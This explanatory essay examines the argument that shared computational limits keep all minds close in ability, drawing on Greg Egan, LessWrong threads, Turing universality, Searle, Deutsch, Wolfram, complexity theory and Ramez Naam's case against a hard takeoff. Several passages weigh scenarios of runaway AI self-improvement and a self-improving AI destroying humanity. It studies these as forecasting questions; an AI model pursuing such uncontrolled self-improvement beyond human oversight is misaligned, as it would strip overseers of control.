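# Do Shared Computational Limits Keep Minds Close in Ability?

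## The argument and the reply to it

According to the shared-limits argument, all minds, biological or digital, face the same computational limits and therefore cannot differ greatly in ability. A digital mind is one that runs as software, whether a trained AI system or an emulation of a brain. The argument comes up mostly in debates about superintelligence, meaning a mind or group of minds far more capable than any human. If the argument is sound, superintelligence cannot exist. Critics usually accept the limits but deny that they keep minds close in ability, because software can run faster than a brain and be copied by anyone who has the files.

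The Australian novelist Greg Egan, a mathematics graduate and former programmer, argued for shared limits in Russell Blackford's *Aurealis interview* (2009). Blackford had asked him how Copernicus and Darwin had undermined the idea that humans are special. Egan thought this process had an end. He said humans have "already crossed a threshold" that in a certain sense puts them on an equal footing with any other being that has mastered abstract reasoning. He modeled the threshold on Turing completeness, or universality, which means that a computer can carry out any computation another computer can, given enough time and memory. He said he could program his 1988 Amiga 500 to do anything his 2008 iMac did, apart from responding to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspected that something broadly similar holds for minds. Aliens with a billion-year-old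 culture would have plenty to tell us, but with patience and "a very large notebook" humans could come to understand it.

This claim is about what a mind can understand when it has no deadline. Egan allowed in the same answer that other beings might think faster than humans or have easier access to more facts. His exception for real-time events is also larger than it looks, because much of life consists of responding to events before somebody else does, as in trading, driving, fighting a war or getting to a patent first.

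### The exchange on LessWrong

The reply comes from a 2011 comment thread on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The mathematician John Baez had interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that a self-improving AI could destroy humanity unless its designers first work out how to make it "friendly", and that this work matters more than environmentalism. Parts 2 and 3 of the interview were out by the end of March. Under the forum's post about them, *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*, one reader complained that Baez had answered an extremely convincing case with "Ably argued!" and then presumably gone back to his daily pursuits. On 24 April Baez published a longer answer explaining why he would stay with his own environmental project. The forum member XiXiDu shared that answer on LessWrong in *What To Do* (2011), and the exchange about Egan is in the comments there.

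Egan became part of the argument because he, or someone the forum took to be him, had joined the discussion with Baez and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky put the odds of badly built AI wiping out humanity at easily more than 10 percent. Egan thought such scenarios "immensely unlikely" and said the attempt to tell altruists where their money should go was laughable.

One commenter, an admirer of Egan's novel *Permutation City*, tried to explain the dismissal. The commenter wrote that a recurring theme of Egan's fiction is that "all minds face the same fundamental computing bottlenecks", which rules out large inborn differences in thinking power. The commenter had always assumed this was a storytelling convenience, but it now seemed to be the basis of Egan's real opinion, and one he had not defended. The commenter was writing from memory and admitted to having no links, so the wording is a reader's summary.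 It is also stronger than what Egan told Blackford, because a shared bottleneck would presumably limit speed as well, and Egan had allowed speed to vary.

Another commenter answered that, even if the summary were true, very little would follow. AIs could still be millions of times faster than humans. Copying would let their population explode and would shorten the time they need for training and experiments. They could coordinate better than people do. Their average ability in every field could rise to the best level found in any existing animal or machine, with the obvious flaws repaired. The commenter added that human science has already produced decisive technological gaps between groups of people, and that the Industrial Revolution changed growth rates enormously without any change in human brains. Even extreme confidence that qualitative superintelligence is impossible would therefore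 not rule out "an explosion of AI capabilities".

The first commenter agreed at once. They had drafted the same thought but discarded it because they couldn't express it clearly. They also found it strange that Egan's own stories sometimes contain civilizations that are out of each other's reach because their computing speeds differ so much. Neither participant believed the shared-limits argument, so nobody in the exchange challenged the reply.

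### The steps of the argument

The argument is easier to follow in numbered steps. The first four stay close to what Egan said in the interview, though he described minds as natural, material processes and did not explicitly call them computations.

1. A mind is a natural process, and its thinking is a form of computation.
2. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
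3. A human who can reason abstractly, and who has paper to extend a limited memory, is universal in this sense.
4. So no other mind can think or understand anything that a human could not, given enough time and paper.
5. Minds that can understand the same things can get roughly the same amount done in a given time.
6. So no mind, and no group of minds, can be vastly more capable than humans.

Step 4 is a denial of qualitative superiority, the ability to think or understand what another mind could not, however much time and paper it had. Step 6 is a denial of any large capability gap, a difference in what two minds, or two groups of minds, can get done in the world in a given time. People who argue about "superintelligence" without saying which they mean can end up arguing about different things.

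Steps 1 to 4 are open to dispute. Step 2 is standard theory of computation, but step 3 extends it to people by analogy, and Egan himself only suspected that the analogy holds. Whether a notebook can stand in for a larger working memory is a separate question. Even if all four steps are right, step 6 does not follow without step 5, and universality does not support step 5. Universality concerns what a machine can compute given unlimited time, while a capability gap is by definition about how long the work takes. Suppose Egan's iMac is a thousand times faster than his Amiga. The two machines can compute exactly the same things, but a job that takes the iMac ten hours takes the Amiga ten thousand, which is more than a year, so no business would treat them as equals.

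A reader who signed as D saw the difficulty as soon as Blackford (2009) posted the passage on his blog, in *Interview with Greg Egan*. D was willing to believe that he, Einstein and the alien were all Turing machines (the idealised computers that theorists use to define universality), but he doubted that this was worth much, because his own time is limited. He also pointed to two chess programs of the day, Chessmaster and Rybka. Both run on the same hardware, yet by his figure Rybka is about 400 points stronger on the Elo scale, the rating system that chess players use. With that lead, Rybka can expect to take about ten points out of every eleven games. The two programs don't differ in hardware speed or universality, so Rybka's advantage comes from software that makes better use of the same machine.

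The most direct way to defend step 5 is to claim that human thinking is already close to the best that the limits permit. That would be a substantial claim about human brains, and it needs its own evidence, because a limit shared by all minds doesn't show how close humans are to it. The speed of light, for example, limits both a cyclist and a space probe, even though the probe is much faster.

Another way is to let humans use whatever the digital minds have. A commenter in *What To Do* interpreted some of Egan's 2008 remarks as meaning that humans would always be able to get non-conscious software tools and use them well enough to keep up with the AIs of the day. The commenter thought this hypothetical was irrelevant, since nothing guarantees that people will have the right tools when they need them. The idea has some merit, because people already use software for work that no unaided brain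 could finish. But a tool that waits for a person to read its output and decide on the next step works at that person's speed, and step 5 had to explain away the difference in speed between humans and digital minds.

The last way, and probably the most promising, is to say that thinking is seldom what limits results. If progress in medicine depends on trials that take years, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster will spend most of its time waiting. An input that holds back progress when thinking is abundant, such as experiments or computing power, is a research bottleneck. Bottlenecks may well keep some capability gaps small, but they do so field by field and have nothing to do with universality.

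A commenter in the same thread pointed out, however, that steady gains on one measure can bring far greater gains on another. An investor who gets a little better at predicting markets can compound that advantage into exponential gains in wealth. A small edge in strategy brings disproportionately large gains once it lets one side reliably outmanoeuvre the other. If that is right, step 5 can fail even between minds that are fairly close in ability.

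None of this makes a capability explosion likely. The LessWrong reply listed possibilities that the shared limits leave open, but a possibility that nobody has ruled out may still never happen. Egan made a similar point in the *Aurealis* interview, when Blackford asked him about the transhumanists who admire his books. He described their idea of an AI that can rewrite itself and gets better at doing so each time, until it is effectively omnipotent. He conceded that this "doesn't obviously violate the laws of physics or logic", but objected to the confidence of people who think it overwhelmingly likely. That objection doesn't rely on step 6, so a reader could accept both it and the LessWrong reply. The remaining disagreement is about how much faster AIs would be, how many copies would run, how well they would coordinate, and what returns this would bring.

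### Three kinds of limit

"The same computational limits" can refer to at least three different things, and they restrict minds in different ways.

Some problems have no computational solution. An example is the halting problem, since no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. The first commenter on LessWrong recalled, without giving a reference, that Egan's case against runaway AI rested on arguments of this kind. Such limits apply to every digital mind, and to humans too if step 1 is true. They help little in comparing the two, because they rule out the same tasks for both and do not determine how well each performs the others.

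Other problems can be solved, but only by methods that take too long. Computational complexity is the study of how fast the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For some problems, the time needed by every known method grows so steeply that a much faster computer can handle only slightly larger cases. Most computer scientists expect that no method avoids this growth, which is roughly the unproven conjecture P ≠ NP. These limits are a more serious problem for the reply, because they could reduce the advantage of speed. One participant in *What To Do* argued that they make a rapid explosion much less likely, though not impossible. Another answered that for many purposes it is enough to find a solution that is close to the best, or just better than people's previous guesses.

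Physics also limits how fast a mind can think. Signals take time to travel, computation uses energy, and hardware has to get rid of its heat, so there is an upper bound on how much computing a given machine can do in a second. This bound is again the same for brains and chips, but it doesn't determine how far below it each one falls.

### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms that a superior mind might take. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively far smarter.

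Most of the LessWrong reply fits into this scheme. Minds that run millions of times faster would be a speed superintelligence, and large, well-coordinated populations of copies would be a collective one. Step 4 of the argument conflicts with neither of these, and only partly with Bostrom's third form, because his "quality" is a looser notion than qualitative superiority. A mind that sees in a minute what a gifted human would need thirty years and a roomful of notebooks to work out is vastly smarter by any ordinary standard, but it has understood nothing that the human could not understand in principle. The same is true of a mind with peak ability in every field, which the reply also suggests. Each of those abilities already exists in some animal or machine, though no single mind has them all.

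How far speed and numbers can go depends on how digital minds run. An operation is one elementary arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, and engineers measure computing speed in operations per second. A trained AI system, or model, consists largely of a very long list of numbers. During training, a program tries the model on an enormous quantity of examples and adjusts those numbers a little each time to improve the model's output. Training takes a great many operations, but the developer can reuse the result. Running the trained model means using the finished numbers to compute an output from an input, and each use takes a tiny fraction of the operations that training took.

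A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. It normally writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on those before it. Serial speed is how fast one running copy of the model, called an instance, gets through steps that must happen in order, such as writing these tokens. An operator can run as many instances at once as the hardware can hold, all from the same stored set of numbers, and each starts with everything the model learned in training.

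Copying and speed therefore have different benefits. A thousand instances can read a thousand papers in the time one instance needs to read one, but they cannot write a proof a thousand times faster if each line depends on the line before. That requires higher serial speed.

The commenter who wrote the reply in *What To Do* later estimated roughly how much faster AI research could go. The field was then about half a million hours old, and computer elements can operate about a million times as fast as the elements of a brain. Taken at face value, those figures mean the field's history could be repeated in half an hour. The commenter more cautiously suggested a few hours or weeks, provided that there was plenty of fast hardware relative to the size of the program, the AI could keep learning without human guidance, and discoveries had been limited by researchers' thinking rather than by chip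 speed. The participant who had raised the matter of hard problems replied that all those extra hours of thought might yield only very small improvements in the algorithms, and perhaps a difficult proof that the existing ones were already about as good as they could be.

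## What any general reasoner could understand, given enough time

Steps 2 to 4 of the shared-limits argument use the fact that computers are universal to draw a conclusion about what people can understand. Hardly anyone disputes that fact, but people disagree about whether carrying out a computation amounts to understanding it.

### Turing machines and simulation

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing set out to define what it means to calculate by following rules. He started from a person working with pencil and paper and removed everything inessential, leaving an imaginary device now called a Turing machine. It has a tape of squares, as long as the job requires, and each square holds one symbol or a blank. The machine reads one square at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a finite table of rules specifies what to write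 in the square, which way to move and which state to enter next.

A machine that adds one to a binary number needs only three rules and no concept of number. It starts at the right-hand digit. If it finds a 1, it writes 0 and moves one square left. If it finds a 0, it writes 1 and stops. If it finds a blank, it does the same. Given 1011, which is eleven in binary, it changes the last two digits to 0, changes the 0 before them to 1 and stops. The tape now holds 1100, or twelve.

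Other tables of rules can sort a list or play chess. Turing saw that one machine could do all these jobs, because a table of rules can be written as symbols on a tape. He designed a universal machine that reads another machine's table and imitates that machine. It looks up the other machine's current state and symbol, finds the matching rule, makes the change on a section of its own tape that represents the other machine's tape, and records the new state. Then it does the same for the next step. Reproducing another process step by step according to its rules is called simulation. It usually takes longer than the original process because every step requires some looking up.

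Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating by hand, so a person with a pencil and enough paper and time can carry out any computation the machine can. Nobody has found a physical process that computes something a Turing machine cannot. If thinking is a physical process and no such exception turns up, that person could simulate any mind.

Strictly speaking, nothing in the real world is universal, because an ideal Turing machine never runs out of tape and any real machine can. A commenter on the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* objected that humans have neither infinite memory nor unlimited programmability. Another replied that people can make more memory whenever they need it. That answers the point about memory well enough, since a Turing machine also uses only a finite amount of tape at any moment, but it doesn't answer the point about programmability.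 Nobody can wipe a brain and load it with something else, so people may be stuck with some built-in ways of thinking.

### Problems that no computer can solve

Turing also proved that the halting problem is undecidable, which means that no machine can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if it ran on its own text. If H outputs yes, D loops forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D runs on its own text, it therefore loops forever if H outputs that it will stop, and stops if H outputs that it won't. H's output is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

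The proof that the halting problem is undecidable only rules out a method that works for every program, so minds can still differ greatly in how many individual cases they settle. For example, a program could search for positive whole numbers that satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, where n is greater than 2, and stop when it finds some. Fermat's Last Theorem implies that this program would never stop. Mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove the theorem, but no law of computation rules out a mind that could prove it in an afternoon.

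### Four defences of a common level

In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson used universality to question whether future AIs would be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to dogs. He was responding to Ray Kurzweil's prediction that technology would let people transcend biology by about 2045. Aaronson thought superintelligent machines were possible but probably very far off.

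He compared this idea with the mistake of expecting some further kind of machine to be as far beyond Turing machines as they are beyond finite automata. A Turing machine can check whether the brackets match in a formula of any length. A finite automaton cannot, because the task requires counting without limit and it has only states and rules, with no tape to write on. But computer scientists know that above a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other, though some are slower.

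Aaronson granted that a human who thought ten thousand times faster would be "a pretty impressive fellow". The rest of us would need 27 years to follow one day of a history made by such people. So he argued against qualitative superiority but accepted an enormous gap in capability. His argument is also an analogy. Computing machines have a highest level, which suggests that minds might have one too, but doesn't show that humans have reached it.

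A stronger version of the argument, from 2026, is that the word "superintelligence" is a mistake. On this view, the faster processing, larger memories and instant sharing of knowledge that people cite when they predict superhuman minds are better equipment for the same kind of intelligence. The reasoning is that a mind has eight ways to cope with missing information or conflicting demands, and that more computing power improves them but cannot add a ninth. This won't persuade anyone who doubts that there are only eight. A better argument is that it is unclear why anyone should call a result intelligent if an AI could never explain it to a patient human. But Go players already use results of roughly this kind. Sometimes the only available reason for preferring a move is that a strong program rates it higher, and the move still helps them win.

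The physicist David Deutsch makes the boldest claim, arguing in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can explain anything that can be explained. In one passage of *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, he replies to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch answers that if the problem is speed or memory, computers can supply more of both, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If no machine could make up for what we lack, he argues, then Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch regards as an appeal to the supernatural.

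Rees can reject that last step. Quantum theory is explicable even though no chimpanzee can explain it, so something could also be explicable but beyond human understanding. Deutsch objects that a realm only superhumans can explain is an arbitrary invention, no better than Greek myth. This is a fair objection to claiming to know that such a realm exists, but it doesn't show that none exists.

In *David Deutsch*, Deutsch told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why he thinks brain hardware is no obstacle to understanding. Brains are universal computers, so their hardware limits only their speed and memory. People could raise both to the level of any other being, because they could use whatever technology made that being fast. Even if some ability depends on a special part of the brain, he argued, that part works by sending electrical signals and changing the levels of chemicals. An artificial device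 that worked out the same signals could replace it, and a person who lacked the ability could have the device fitted to gain it.

But a brain implant changes the person, and step 4 is about a human with only time and paper. If someone needs an implant to understand an idea, Deutsch's opponents can reply that an unmodified human cannot understand it.

Deutsch also doesn't claim that every universal computer is a universal explainer. He guesses that every true AI would be a universal explainer, and he allows that there could be other levels of universality in between. One commenter in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* noted that he wouldn't need this caution if the two kinds of universality were the same. Another answered that separating them removes the main reason for believing that people are universal explainers. Turing proved that universal computers are possible, but nobody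 has proved anything similar about explanation. If there were an idea that no human could think of, no human could offer it as a counterexample.

The computer scientist and physicist Stephen Wolfram puts the threshold for universality much lower. His Principle of Computational Equivalence holds that systems above a low level of complexity generally perform computations as sophisticated as any can be. This seems to help the shared-limits argument because it puts human brains on a level with every possible computer, but it also puts a great many simple programs and natural processes on that level. If such equivalence were enough for understanding, those programs and processes would understand as much as we do.

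Wolfram doesn't draw that conclusion in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025). He describes what brains do as distinctly weaker than general computation. A brain reduces a mass of sensory data to a small stream of decisions. It has a fixed number of neurons and a small working memory, the memory it can read and rewrite while it thinks. Adults can hold perhaps five or seven items there, and Wolfram thinks this is one reason people generally can't run computer code in their heads.

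Many processes are what Stephen Wolfram calls computationally irreducible, meaning that the only general way to find out what they will do is to work through every step. Every such process also contains regularities that allow shortcuts, and brains depend on these. For example, an astronomer can predict an eclipse without calculating how every atom in the Moon will move. If understanding means finding and using shortcuts, two universal computers can understand very different amounts.

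Wolfram expects bigger brains to handle more concepts and reach higher levels of abstraction. Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, while today's neural networks can contain millions of patterns that work somewhat like concepts. A bigger brain might also see connections between fields that no single human has time to learn, which he says could be fundamentally "beyond us". He is less sure that it would think in a new kind of way, because in his experience most higher abstractions don't feel structurally different once he has understood them. He expects a bigger brain could give us at least a rough, childlike version of its ideas, although we might understand as little as a dog that hears people discussing philosophy and recognizes only an occasional word, such as "sit".

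### The cost of the notebook

Suppose a digital mind performs 10^15 operations per second, a common estimate for the human brain. A person who followed its thinking step by step with a pencil, doing one operation every ten seconds, would need about 300 million years to work through one second of it.

One second of the digital mind's thinking contains 10^15 operations. A person working through them without sleep would need 10^16 seconds, or about 320 million years. At the same rate, one hour of the mind's thinking would take the person more than eighty times the present age of the universe.

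Help from others would shorten the job. If eight billion people divided it perfectly, they would finish one second in about two weeks and one hour in about 140 years. In practice they would be slower, because many operations depend on the results of earlier ones.

Simulating a human brain by hand would also take a lot of paper. Wolfram estimates that a brain has about 100 trillion connections. If a person recorded the strength of each connection on its own line, the simulation would fill about 33 billion notebooks of 3,000 lines each, assuming the person erased old values and reused the lines.

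These numbers don't refute a claim about unlimited time, but people may have to solve some problems by a certain date. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010), a discussion of what is possible in physics, points out that people may need to solve a problem to preserve the conditions that let them solve problems at all. If they take too long, they may never be able to solve it. A civilisation that needs 320 million years to work through one second of thought would have to survive that long to finish.

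Defenders of step 4 can sensibly answer that nobody would learn from a superior mind by simulating it. Students learn calculus from a textbook, not by simulating Newton's brain, and Egan's aliens could presumably write a textbook too. But universality guarantees only the slow method of simulation, and some ideas may have no textbook version that a human can follow.

### Following the rules without understanding

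The slow method might not produce understanding even if somebody completed it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back other characters, which Chinese readers take for sensible answers. The man has run a program for answering questions in Chinese, but he doesn't understand the language.

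Searle wanted to show that running a program is not enough for understanding. Many of his critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and the notes, understands Chinese. Neither view supports step 4, because on both views the man himself does not understand Chinese. A human who simulated a superintelligence could likewise finish without learning what any of the computation was about.

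Deutsch likes to quote Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. A commenter in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* agreed, but added that Einstein wrote things down to save memory and catch errors, and took the important points back into his own head, where he could reason with them further. The man in Searle's Chinese room doesn't understand his notes in this way. The commenter thought that a person could come to understand anything if extra hardware gradually became part of their mind. But the enlarged person might be unable to explain the result to their former self, just as an adult cannot explain to a kindergartner what group theory implies for semiconductor physics. The child could learn all the symbol manipulations involved without knowing what they were for.

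Another commenter used the example of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits. With endless time and paper, the commenter could probably compute its value for 5 and 5 but would not understand the result in any useful sense. People can also understand things without computing them. A mathematician can show in a few lines that the value for 5 and 5 is odd, although nobody could write it out.

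### Chimpanzees and linear algebra

Critics of the shared-limits argument conclude that one mind can simulate another without sharing its understanding, and so remain far below it in ability. For example, a trainer might teach a chimpanzee to follow the rules of a universal Turing machine, since the simplest ones have only a handful. Given unlimited time and paper, the chimpanzee could then simulate the brain of a physicist. The simulated physicist would understand quantum theory, but the chimpanzee would understand only that correct moves earn food.

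A real chimpanzee would make mistakes, lose interest and be unable to check its work, while people can handle symbols reliably and notice when something has gone wrong. The important threshold is therefore psychological, and Egan himself put it at abstract reasoning. Universality alone cannot explain why humans are above it and chimpanzees below.

Some defenders argue that comprehension appeared once, with humans, and that there is no second threshold above it. They challenge the idea that a superior mind would be to humans as humans are to dogs by asking what is to dogs as dogs are to humans. The best candidate may be a fish, but fish don't find dogs incomprehensible, because they don't comprehend anything in the relevant sense.

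Critics find it suspicious that the only threshold should be the one our ancestors had to cross before they could start farming. A good reply is that the first species able to accumulate knowledge would start doing so long before evolution had made it much cleverer, so it would probably be just above the threshold. But that also suggests that humans are close to the lowest level of ability at which a species can build a civilisation, and it gives no reason to think they are close to the highest.

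Deutsch told Patel that it would probably be possible to give an ape a fully human intellect by changing its neurons to run a human mind's program. But he said this would create a new person inside the ape's brain. Success would show that the ape's hardware was good enough, but not that the ape could have learned quantum theory by studying.

Differences among humans are a more awkward problem. Some people never master linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, although they could learn to carry out the steps of a Turing machine. Patel raised a similar objection with Deutsch. He cited a survey in which 21 to 24 percent of Americans scored at the lowest level of literacy and could not, for example, find the expiry date on a driver's licence. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing.

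Deutsch answered yes. Brain damage can prevent a person from learning, he said, but it cannot account for 24 percent of a population. The rest of the difference must be software, meaning what people have learned, what they want and the culture they live in. He mentioned somebody who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Deutsch's own relatives had to migrate, so they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

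Patel replied that the IQ scores of identical twins who grow up in different families correlate at 0.8, about as closely as one person's scores on different days. Deutsch suggested that the cause might be something researchers haven't measured, such as how adults treat a child at around age four in response to some trait the twins share, but he had no evidence for this explanation. However, neither IQ tests nor surveys of reading in English measure what someone could learn in unlimited time.

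If Deutsch is right, and software alone can keep an adult from understanding quantum computing for a lifetime, then an AI with better software could be as far ahead of today's physicists as they are ahead of that adult. Another possible answer is that some people are above the threshold and others are below it. Step 4 would then hold for good mathematicians but not for everyone.

### How much fits in one head

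A person can store any number of notes but can think about only a few at once. The commenter in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* who objected to infinite memory argued that a limit on quantity therefore becomes a limit on quality. If an idea has a hundred parts that make sense only together, writing them on a hundred cards may not help a person understand it.

The usual reply is that one item can stand for many. A chess master sees a castled king as one unit, where a beginner sees a king, a rook and three pawns. Mathematicians name a complicated construction and then use it as a single object in the next one. They can also check a long proof line by line without holding all of it in mind. This works very well for the ideas people have had so far, but nobody knows whether every idea can be divided into pieces small enough for a human to understand.

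Two of Wolfram's examples show how hard it is to find a clear case. People can fly helicopters, but they never managed to fly quadcopters until digital controllers took over most of the controls, because there was too much to control at once. But this is a limit on acting in real time, and step 4 allows unlimited time. The other example is combinators, a notation more than a century old that represents every computation as pure structure. Most people find them almost impossible to understand, but Wolfram suspects that they are beyond all systems that work like brains, so a bigger brain might do no better.

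Part of the disagreement comes from the word "understand". Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, distinguish having an accurate scientific representation of something from grasping that representation intuitively. Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Mathematicians can work out that it has 16 corners, 32 edges and 24 square faces, but probably none of them can picture it as they picture a cube. Similarly, quantum mechanics gives extremely accurate predictions that even physicists find hard to make sense of.

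Step 4 is much more plausible for accurate representation than for intuitive grasp. A mind that could picture four dimensions might see at a glance what a human mathematician has to derive. The human could still check the result, and for many purposes that is enough. But if intuitive grasp counts as understanding, such a mind would be qualitatively superior in one respect.

### Ideas that nobody can conceive

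David Wolpert, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that humans can get around their limits just by writing more down. In an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, he notes that his dog can fetch a ball but probably cannot imagine that the can its food comes in is made from processed rock. The dog also has no way to know that it is missing this idea. Wolpert asks whether humans miss ideas in the same way. In a longer treatment, Wolpert (2022) adds that human mathematics is ultimately formulated in human language. If that language is deeply limited, the mathematics may be too, and a larger notebook would only hold more of the same kind of symbols.

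Boudry and colleagues review related views from several philosophers and linguists. Colin McGinn argues that the human mind understands things by breaking them into simple elements that interact according to laws, and that consciousness cannot be understood this way. Noam Chomsky thinks it follows from biology that some questions will remain mysteries to us. Jerry Fodor argues more broadly that any finite thinking system, biological or not, has a structure that makes some thoughts unavailable to it.

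Fodor's view would apply to digital minds too, but it gives the shared-limits argument less support than it might seem to, because all minds could have blind spots without having the same ones. A digital mind with a different structure might be able to think something that no human could, even if humans could also think things that it couldn't.

The main reply to Wolpert and the others is that human language and mathematics don't have a fixed range. People invented negative numbers, calculus and programming languages when older tools were not enough, and they can invent more. Boudry and colleagues argue that writing, mathematics, instruments, computers and cooperation between scientists can be combined in an unlimited number of ways. They also point out that the scientific community as a whole understands the discovery of the Higgs boson in full detail, though probably no single scientist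 does. Anyone who claims that humans can't solve a problem should therefore have to show that no combination of these aids would bring us closer to solving it.

This is a strong reply to McGinn, who names a particular problem and says that we cannot solve it. It is weaker against Wolpert, who doesn't claim to know which ideas are out of reach. An endless supply of new notations also need not cover everything, just as the even numbers go on forever without including 3. And if only a whole community can understand something, then step 4 has become a claim about humanity rather than an individual human.

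Boudry and colleagues doubt that science will ever come to a complete stop. If there are limits, they think progress is more likely to slow down, with researchers using more and more resources for smaller and smaller gains. A problem could then be within human reach in principle but require more resources than any human society was willing or able to commit, while a faster mind could still solve it.

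## Hard problems and what they rule out

How much a mind gains from being faster depends on how quickly the work grows as a problem gets larger. On some problems a thousandfold increase in speed helps very little, and several critics of AI forecasts conclude from this that no AI could become far more capable than humans.

### Polynomial and exponential growth

A teacher could find the two students in a class who are closest in height by comparing every pair. With n students this takes about n²/2 comparisons, so a class twice as large takes about four times as long. Computer scientists call this polynomial growth because the time grows roughly as a fixed power of n.

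Suppose instead that a removal firm wants to load a lorry as close as possible to its weight limit, and a program tries every selection from n boxes. Each box is either in or out, so there are 2ⁿ selections. The work grows exponentially, doubling with each extra box. At a billion selections per second, the program takes about one second for 30 boxes and more than 36 years for 60.

Extra computing power therefore goes much further on some problems than on others:

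| Time needed for a problem of size n | With 1,000 times more computing | With 1,000,000 times more computing |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1,000 times larger | 1,000,000 times larger |
| n² | about 32 times larger | 1,000 times larger |
| n³ | 10 times larger | 100 times larger |
| 2ⁿ | about 10 more items | about 20 more items |

If the number of steps grows as n², a computer a thousand times faster can handle a problem about 31.6 times larger in the same time, because 31.6 is roughly the square root of 1,000. If the number of steps grows as 2ⁿ, the faster computer can handle only about ten more items, because ten doublings multiply the steps by 1,024. With such a computer, the removal firm could go from 60 boxes to only about 70 in the same 36 years.

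### P, NP and the travelling salesman

In the travelling salesman problem, the goal is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list once and returns to the start. The yes-or-no version is whether there is such a route shorter than, say, 5,000 kilometres. Anyone can check a proposed route by adding up the distances, but finding one that is short enough may be much harder.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time, as it can with a proposed route. Every problem in P is also in NP. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems in NP cannot be solved in polynomial time, which would make checking an answer fundamentally easier than finding one for those problems.

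A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give polynomial-time methods for every problem in NP. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, no method can find the shortest route in polynomial time for every possible list of cities. This limit applies to every computer and every mind that works like one.

A program that tries every route between 25 cities has to check about 3 × 10²³ of them, which would take almost ten million years at a billion per second. A method from the 1960s avoids most of this work by storing the best way to cover each group of cities and reusing it. It needs roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps for n cities, so the same machine would finish 25 cities in about 21 seconds. The number of steps still grows exponentially, and 60 cities would take about 130,000 years. As with Rybka and Chessmaster, the better program can do far more on the same hardware,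 although both route-finding programs eventually become too slow as cities are added.

### Naam's case against a runaway AI

A "hard takeoff" is a very fast version of the runaway self-improvement that Egan doubted, in which an AI rewrites itself or designs its successors. The novelist Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, argues that predictions of a hard takeoff are almost certainly wrong because most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get larger. His main example is chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, but chemists still can't calculate exactly how more than a few electrons will behave. They use approximations, and even the fastest and least accurate ones take time that grows with the square of the problem's size.

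Naam first made the argument in guest posts on fellow novelist Charlie Stross's blog. In the original version, he supposed that designing intelligence is also an N² problem. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself.

He doesn't show how he got this number, but it is easy to reproduce. If the team's ability is 1 and the AI's is 2, the AI can do twice as much design work. If the work grows as the square of the ability it produces, twice the work gives only √2 times the ability, or about 1.41. That is about 0.7 times the AI's own ability of 2.

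But by the same rule, the team, with an ability of 1, should have been able to design only a mind with an ability of 1, and the example begins with the team having built one with an ability of 2. The essayist Gwern points out another problem in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The AI could copy itself, which would give it a successor 100 percent as intelligent with almost no effort.

Naam's revised version drops the 70 percent figure. The AI now designs a successor 40 percent more intelligent than itself, which designs one 19 percent more intelligent, and the gains shrink until intelligence has doubled in total. These numbers follow if the difficulty of building a mind is the square of its ability. The team built a mind with an ability of 2, which is a job of difficulty 4. The AI can do twice as much as the team in the same time, so it can do a job of difficulty 8 and produce a mind with an ability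 of √8, or 2.83. That mind can do a job of difficulty 11.3 and produce one with an ability of 3.36. A mind with an ability of 4 can do a job of difficulty 16, which is just enough to produce another mind with the same ability.

This ceiling exists because every generation starts from nothing, with the same time and hardware as the last. Engineers usually build on their predecessors' work. If the AI adds its 8 units of work to the team's 4, the total is 12 and the next mind has an ability of 3.46. The two after that reach 5.1 and 6.8, and each later generation adds nearly 2. Ability then has no ceiling, but its growth settles into a steady pace instead of exploding. Naam is therefore right that N² difficulty would prevent ever-faster growth on fixed hardware, but his claim that improvement would stop depends on each generation discarding earlier work.

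Even his ceiling would leave a large capability gap, since a mind with an ability of 4 is four times as capable as the entire team that started the process. Gwern makes a similar objection to Naam's demand for "escape velocity", arguing that improvement doesn't have to go on forever to matter, as long as it stops well above humans.

Naam also offers corporations as evidence. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help to design the next ones. This has helped computing power double at a roughly constant rate, without the doublings speeding up. That is reasonable evidence against a near-instant takeoff, but poor evidence that capabilities stay close together, since anything that doubles at a constant rate grows exponentially.

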